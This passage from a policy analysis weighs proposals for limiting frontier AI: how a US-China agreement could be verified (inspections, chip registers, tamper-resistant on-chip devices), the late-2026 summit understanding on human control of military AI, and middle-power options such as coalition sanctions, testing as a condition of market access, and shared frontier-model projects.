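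### Checking compliance when members' means differ

The United States and China can watch each other with satellites, intercepted communications and spies, but most other states cannot do the same. The draft therefore lets each great power check compliance on its own and requires the technical body to pass all its information to both. Other members would rely mainly on the technical body, and the draft does not promise them the same access.

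Any member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's call, up to 20 times a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, while a smaller member would need help from one of them to do the same.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, avoids this problem. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it, and the accused state has no vote. A similar rule would make the AI agreement fairer, but a great power might then refuse to sign.

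The drafters think data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. At the speed they assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, but would need more than three years to train a model with 10²⁶.

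The methods for closing this gap are at very different stages:

| Method | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, electricity records, informants | Available, and most useful for large data centres |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Proven at nuclear sites, but need adapting to data centres |
| International chip register | Proposed, and could start from sellers' records |
| Telling training apart from ordinary use | Partly possible, through measurements and slower connections between chips |
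| Tamper-resistant checks on the chips themselves | Designs, for use against a determined state |

The drafters rely on a 2024 estimate that chips able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take only months. More than a year later, the drafters knew of no significant progress. Until such chips exist, they propose stationing inspectors at the data centres and switching off any chips whose use cannot be verified.

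*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how an on-chip system could work between governments that distrust each other. An extra processor beside each AI chip would prove what the chip had been doing or prevent forbidden uses. If the United States built this processor, the Chinese government might suspect a hidden flaw that only the Americans could exploit. Each side could therefore build its own version, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

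Other countries could trust such a device as long as the two blocs did not collude, which is a weak assurance in a coalition that the two blocs run together. The design would also need to guard against a government making its own processor give wrong results to lock the other side's chips.

Factories could also introduce flaws, so Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random one in every 1,000 finished devices in great detail. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. Sampling therefore protects better against secret training of a powerful model, which would require many tampered devices, than against theft of such a model, which might require only one.

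### Where the talks stand

The proposal also outlines a gradual path to the agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on prohibited uses of AI, then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports each year and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that, while testing ways to verify them. By late November 2026 the two governments had taken some early steps on this path.

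In September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. The two sides also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what each side would tell the other. Such a channel is easy to agree on because both governments benefit from avoiding misunderstandings and neither has to give up any capability.

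Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This goes beyond a 2024 agreement between the two countries about AI control over nuclear weapons.

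VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Its scope depends largely on how the word "major" is interpreted. If a commander orders an attack and a thousand drones then choose their own targets, one government could say that a human was involved and the other could disagree.

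Both armed forces also have reasons to interpret the understanding loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. In September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. A US Senate bill is meant to preserve human accountability in the American military, but Congress has not passed it.

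Bessent did not announce any commitment to slow development. He said the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called American progress at the frontier the best defence against Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

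Trump was somewhat more open to common rules. Frudd reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. But he ruled out any rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Both objections would probably apply to an agreement that banned most frontier training.

Chinese leaders also have reasons both for and against an agreement. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's Express Tribune, Mahmood (2026) writes that both governments treat leadership in AI as existential, and reports that China's top intelligence official has called AI a serious threat to the Communist Party's rule. Xi's attack on Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook" shows that he rejects limits designed by an American-led group, but not necessarily limits that China helps to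 write.

### Should the United States secure a lead first?

Mahmood describes an American argument for postponing serious negotiations. By some estimates, American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Some policymakers want to extend this lead to as much as two years, mainly by closing loopholes in export controls. Chinese leaders might then prefer an immediate deal to a more lopsided one later.

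He objects that past arms control treaties worked because they regulated equals. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 and its 2010 successor set the same warhead limits for both sides. But he accepts that in some cases one state agreed to a disadvantage because it could not win the competition, which is what the American policymakers hope for.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is such a case, although it had five members. Japan, the weaker state, accepted a limit on its largest warships equal to 60 per cent of the American or British one, because it could not afford to outbuild the United States. In return, Japan wanted and got a promise from the United States and Britain not to add fortifications to many of their Pacific bases. In 1934, when it was ready to compete again, Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

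A wider gap makes the race less attractive to China, but it can also make an agreement less attractive. Suppose that China now expects −6 from racing and −2 from a halt that leaves it behind. It should sign. If a wider American lead lowers these figures to −9 and −5, it should still sign. But if a halt at that distance would leave it permanently exposed to American pressure, and it puts this at −10, it should keep racing despite the poor odds. (These figures are only an illustration.)

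Whether a halt would serve Chinese leaders therefore depends on what they fear most. It would protect them from an AI system that nobody can control, however far behind they are, but if they mainly fear American dominance, a halt that preserves a two-year American lead would leave them with much of what they want to avoid.

The lead also affects American incentives. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is too far ahead may prefer to race rather than make a deal. An American government with a two-year lead might likewise decide it no longer needed an agreement. Chinese leaders might expect this and distrust its offers.

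Waiting is also risky because building a lead takes time. If American companies advanced twice as fast as Chinese ones, they would need two and a half years to turn a nine-month lead into a two-year one. In the meantime, frontier AI would keep advancing, and the drafters warn that limits become harder to verify as chips spread and models improve. A government that believes dangerous AI is near should therefore negotiate with the lead it has rather than wait for a larger one.

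The United States could still use that lead in the negotiations by offering China more chips for running existing models in exchange for inspections. It could stop deliveries if China refused access. The draft would allow such sales between members if both sides could check that nobody was using the chips to train forbidden models.

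## Coalitions of middle powers without either great power

The United States and China may never agree on a limit, and neither may want to lead other states towards one. That leaves the middle powers, which have economic or technological weight but cannot match either country in frontier AI. Snidal argued that a few large states can take the place of a dominant one, but his states could provide the good themselves. Middle powers cannot provide much restraint by limiting their own frontier AI development, because they do little of it. In 2024 the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models and the rest of the world released 13, according to *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

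Middle powers could work together to stop the great powers from building dangerous AI, to get better terms from them, or to build their own frontier models. These aims can conflict. For example, a group that needs American chips for a shared model would find it hard to embargo the United States.

### Restraining the great powers

A 2025 proposal describes many middle powers as facing a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally themselves with a great power and hope it will respect their sovereignty if it wins the AI race. The proposal argues that this is a bad bet, because a middle power has almost no control over whether the winner's AI causes a catastrophe.

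They want middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. For monitoring they would use a framework like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with its training limits, chip register and inspections. Their own contribution is a way to push other states into that framework without a great power's help:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
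2. If an outsider's AI research crosses a red line, members tighten the export controls and add targeted sanctions.
3. If the research becomes more dangerous, they impose a broad embargo and finally cut all economic ties.
4. In extreme cases, they may treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

All members would impose each penalty together, so that retaliation would not fall on one state alone.

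The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's output and 20 per cent of its people. A government could therefore sign early without having to confront the great powers almost alone. By IMF and United Nations figures for 2025, the population condition is harder to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 30 per cent of world output but only 9 per cent of the population. The EU and India would narrowly meet both conditions by themselves.

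India could therefore ask for a lot in return for signing. Russia was in a similar position after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, because the protocol could not then take effect without Russia. The EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the WTO in May 2004, and Russia ratified the protocol that November.

Members could inspect one another, but the most dangerous research would probably be in the United States or China, which would not have to admit inspectors. Satellites can show large data centres, and suppliers know where they send their machines and memory chips. Neither source would reveal whether a company had automated its own AI research, which the drafters particularly fear, so members might disagree about whether anyone had crossed a red line.

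A great power might also accept the penalties. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an embargo would cost it 100 and that it values a decisive lead in AI at 1,000. It will comply only if continuing raises its chance of getting that lead by less than 10 percentage points. The drafters accept that even complete economic isolation may fail once a great power thinks superintelligence is within reach, so they want the coalition to act early.

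One of them thinks military deterrence would then have a good chance of working. This seems optimistic. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but attacking an American or Chinese data centre would risk a war that none of them could expect to win.

Critics also object that Washington could press members one by one, and there is some evidence that it might. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from an American think tank, describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters obtained in August. The draft says that members of Pax Silica cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation (Kazakhstan had joined both), but the wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

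The same drafter concedes that the first version of the proposal does not address this problem, and suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect. A member under American pressure would then compare the coalition's penalty with the American one and choose the smaller. For South Korea, losing American protection could easily be worse than any penalty its partners could impose. Heavy penalties for defecting could also deter governments from joining, as in the American-Chinese draft.

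The drafter's other answer is that leaders must be convinced of the danger. An American trade concession is not worth much to a leader who expects even the best outcome of the race to leave their country powerless under an American superintelligence.

Few leaders have publicly gone that far. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) launched in September with the support of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds. Even with the whole EU included, these countries have less than a tenth of the world's people.

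### Testing as the price of market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest a milder penalty. They want countries to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept pre-release testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their October commentary. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants, and want a common agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. In *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI* (2026), Snower and Twomey similarly combine common standards with trade measures and sanctions. They consider a coalition second best, because they think global coordination is infeasible.

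The members of LaForge and Orr's group produced about $34 trillion in 2025, by IMF estimates, roughly a tenth more than the United States. AI companies do not publish revenue for this set of countries, so it is harder to say how much they depend on it. Microsoft earned 49 per cent of its revenue outside the United States in the year to June 2025, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about 29 per cent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024. Most of that money did not come from AI. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of its models was outside the United States, but this measures use rather than revenue.

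These figures suggest that the large companies would pay a fair amount to keep the market. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer would lose 15 in profit by leaving. It would comply if testing and audits cost 1, but it would leave if the coalition told it to abandon a new model worth 50. Market access could therefore probably secure tests, but not a long pause. Nordhaus's climate club has the same limitation.

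Companies can also release a model elsewhere first. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU and Apple delayed several AI features there, both citing European rules. Such a delay protects European users from a faulty product, but not from an attacker who uses the same model in another country. It also does nothing about risky models that a company uses only internally.

Chinese developers would be harder to exclude, since anyone can download the models whose weights they publish. A coalition could keep such models out of hospitals and government offices, but probably not off private computers. Strict rules could therefore burden American companies that sell access over the internet more than their Chinese competitors.

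The American government might retaliate, as it threatened to do over the global minimum tax. That threat did not stop other countries from taxing profits earned within their own borders, so a rule about which models a company may sell in Europe might also survive, though a rule about how the company trains them in California would be more vulnerable.

### Trading supplies for access

Middle powers could also bargain for access to American models. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, urges AI safety advocates to focus on these countries' national interests instead of global governance. Leicht wants middle powers to build data centres quickly and offer the computing power to American companies. In return, any model sold in the United States would also be sold in their countries.

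He would sign these deals with companies rather than the American government. A company that depended on data centres in Europe would then have a reason to lobby against export restrictions. The June order against Anthropic shows why this might help but might not be enough. Brookings reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the two models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. American customers also lost access and so had reason to complain, but the company still had to obey.

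Forethought, a research organisation, considers a deal in which middle powers keep supplying chips and the United States keeps providing access to frontier AI. The United States might break the deal once superintelligence had made allied supplies unnecessary. Forethought suggests giving the allies switches that could destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access. This would address the commitment problem, but only if the United States agreed to it while it still needed its allies. The United States would also have to trust every government that held a switch.

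### A shared frontier model

Countries that built a frontier model together would need less access to American ones. They can share the large fixed cost of training, then each pay for its own use. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* bases its case on this cost structure. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book, and using it to printing copies.

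*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* projects that the cost of hardware and electricity for a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Coalition members would run a few core research sites and share the results, perhaps according to what each contributed. Managers with wide freedom would make the daily decisions.

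The blueprint's evidence is mixed. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who left years ago for American companies and may not want to return. The blueprint also relies on Europe having five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. Brookings reports that the EU opened the tender only in July 2026 and does not expect the first gigafactories to operate until about mid-2028. In the data the blueprint uses, the other G7 countries had about 7 per cent as much AI compute as the United States in October 2025.

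Leicht estimates that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years, and expects that to rise by $100 billion for every six months of delay. The blueprint's figures are far lower, mainly because they cover only one training run and one cluster. Staying at the frontier also means paying for researchers, failed experiments and each new generation of chips. Leicht's ideal members are the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. They could afford the cost, about 0.35 per cent of their combined output each year, but he doubts that any finance ministry would borrow for a project with no clear way to earn the money back.

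He also expects the United States to try to stop it. It could impose tariffs, share less intelligence, block the roughly 3 million advanced chips the project would need, or deny its engineers the American AI systems that now write much of the industry's code. Leicht's plan for surviving this has three parts:

1. The project negotiates temporary access to American coding systems and quickly builds its own.
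2. It offers Nvidia large orders, so that the company lobbies for permission to sell.
3. If the United States still refuses, members threaten to slow deliveries of Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory.

Leicht himself thinks the project probably will not happen. The project would also add another competitor to the race that the first proposal is meant to stop. The blueprint expresses the hope that a responsible developer would encourage others to follow its example, but Anthropic had the same hope and is still in the race.

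### The narrower Brookings plan

Brookings advises middle powers to focus on industrial and physical AI, such as systems for robots, hospitals, ports and electricity grids, rather than try to match the United States across the whole of AI. American companies are less established in these areas, and customers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. But Chinese companies are already strong there, and China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The plan therefore concentrates on uses where a Chinese supplier would be a security concern.

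Such a project could start with Noetra, a Japanese venture that has 44 investors and is developing models for robots. Members would receive access in proportion to what they contributed, and major decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single state could control or block the project.

Brookings estimates that even the narrower aim would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European sources could provide only tens of billions. It proposes that governments promise to buy the project's products, so that companies can borrow against future sales. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, mostly on things unrelated to AI. Spending 1 per cent of that on the project's products would amount to €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories.

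The plan's main advantage over Leicht's project is therefore that governments and factories would have a use for the products even if the models never reached the frontier. The plan would not make members independent, because Noetra's planned cluster uses about 27,500 Nvidia chips and the United States could refuse to supply more. It would also do little to restrain frontier AI.

### Unequal leverage inside the group

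Leicht would use the group's hold on chip supplies as a threat, but Brookings advises against this, arguing that it would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. The disagreement matters most to the few states that would have to carry out the threat.

| Possible member | What it could withhold | When the United States would feel it | How it is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Chipmaking machines and their maintenance | Slowly for new machines, sooner for maintenance | ASML needs American parts |
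| Japan | Silicon wafers and coatings | When stocks run out | American troops protect it |
| South Korea | Memory for AI chips | Probably within months | American troops protect it |
| EU, India and Brazil | Customers | When companies lose sales | They need American models and chips |

The Dutch threat would also hurt other possible members, because ASML sells many of its most advanced machines to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. Of the three countries with the strongest supply leverage, only the Netherlands was on the September call's list when the call launched.

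If a member used its leverage, the United States would probably retaliate against that member first. Suppose ten members each gain 10 from belonging to the coalition, and the United States can impose a loss of 12 on any of them. A member that bears the whole loss does better to leave, but if all ten share it, each loses 1.2 and does better to stay. The United States could still break the coalition by penalising all ten, but that would cost American exporters and consumers much more.

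Such sharing requires side payments, and no middle power has an obvious duty to make them. The EU comes closest to being able to make them. If stakes were proportional to output, it would have about 60 per cent of the total in a group with Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia. In the two-stage game, it would need about 64 per cent to keep all six in the coalition. The EU also lacks a single treasury, and its long-term budget requires the agreement of every member government.

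Lithuania's experience is discouraging. In late 2021 China blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. The EU brought a case at the WTO but later dropped it. Taiwan, which had the most to gain from Lithuania's decision, announced a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit. A 2023 EU law allows joint retaliation when another country coerces a member, but it created no compensation fund and does not protect Japan or South Korea.

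A coalition would therefore do better to collect the money before any member used its leverage. Members could pay into a fund that automatically covered part of a partner's lost exports, or promise to buy that partner's goods. Brookings' rule of access for contributions could also help if risking exports counted as a contribution. None of this would replace American military protection, so South Korea and Japan would probably still be cautious.

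### Britain as a coordinator

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should organise the middle powers and take a leading role on AI security. Britain did not sign the September call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised at the United Nations to lead work on a global agreement. Britain also takes over the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

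A middle-power coalition's most useful contribution would be technical. Britain's AI Security Institute has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that many governments wanted to learn from the institute's work, and that Britain planned to cooperate with France, Germany and Canada. Agreeing on a test method is mostly a coordination problem, so Britain would not have to pay or threaten anyone to make progress.

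Britain is less suited to leading a confrontation. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that Britain depends extremely heavily on American technology. ECFR's *Middle powerhouse* adds that Britain, outside the EU and without reliable American support, lacks the scale to resist pressure from the countries it depends on, though it still argues that Britain should lead coalitions.

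In late November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and benefits for the public. The AI Security Institute is preparing technical standards for discussion.

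The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact would need their approval. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes an official's hope for something like a "coalition of the willing", but says few people know what form the compact will take. If either great power refused, Britain could offer the standards to the states that wanted them. The EU and India could then make the tests a condition of selling AI in their markets. Britain could not enforce that condition alone because its market is smaller.
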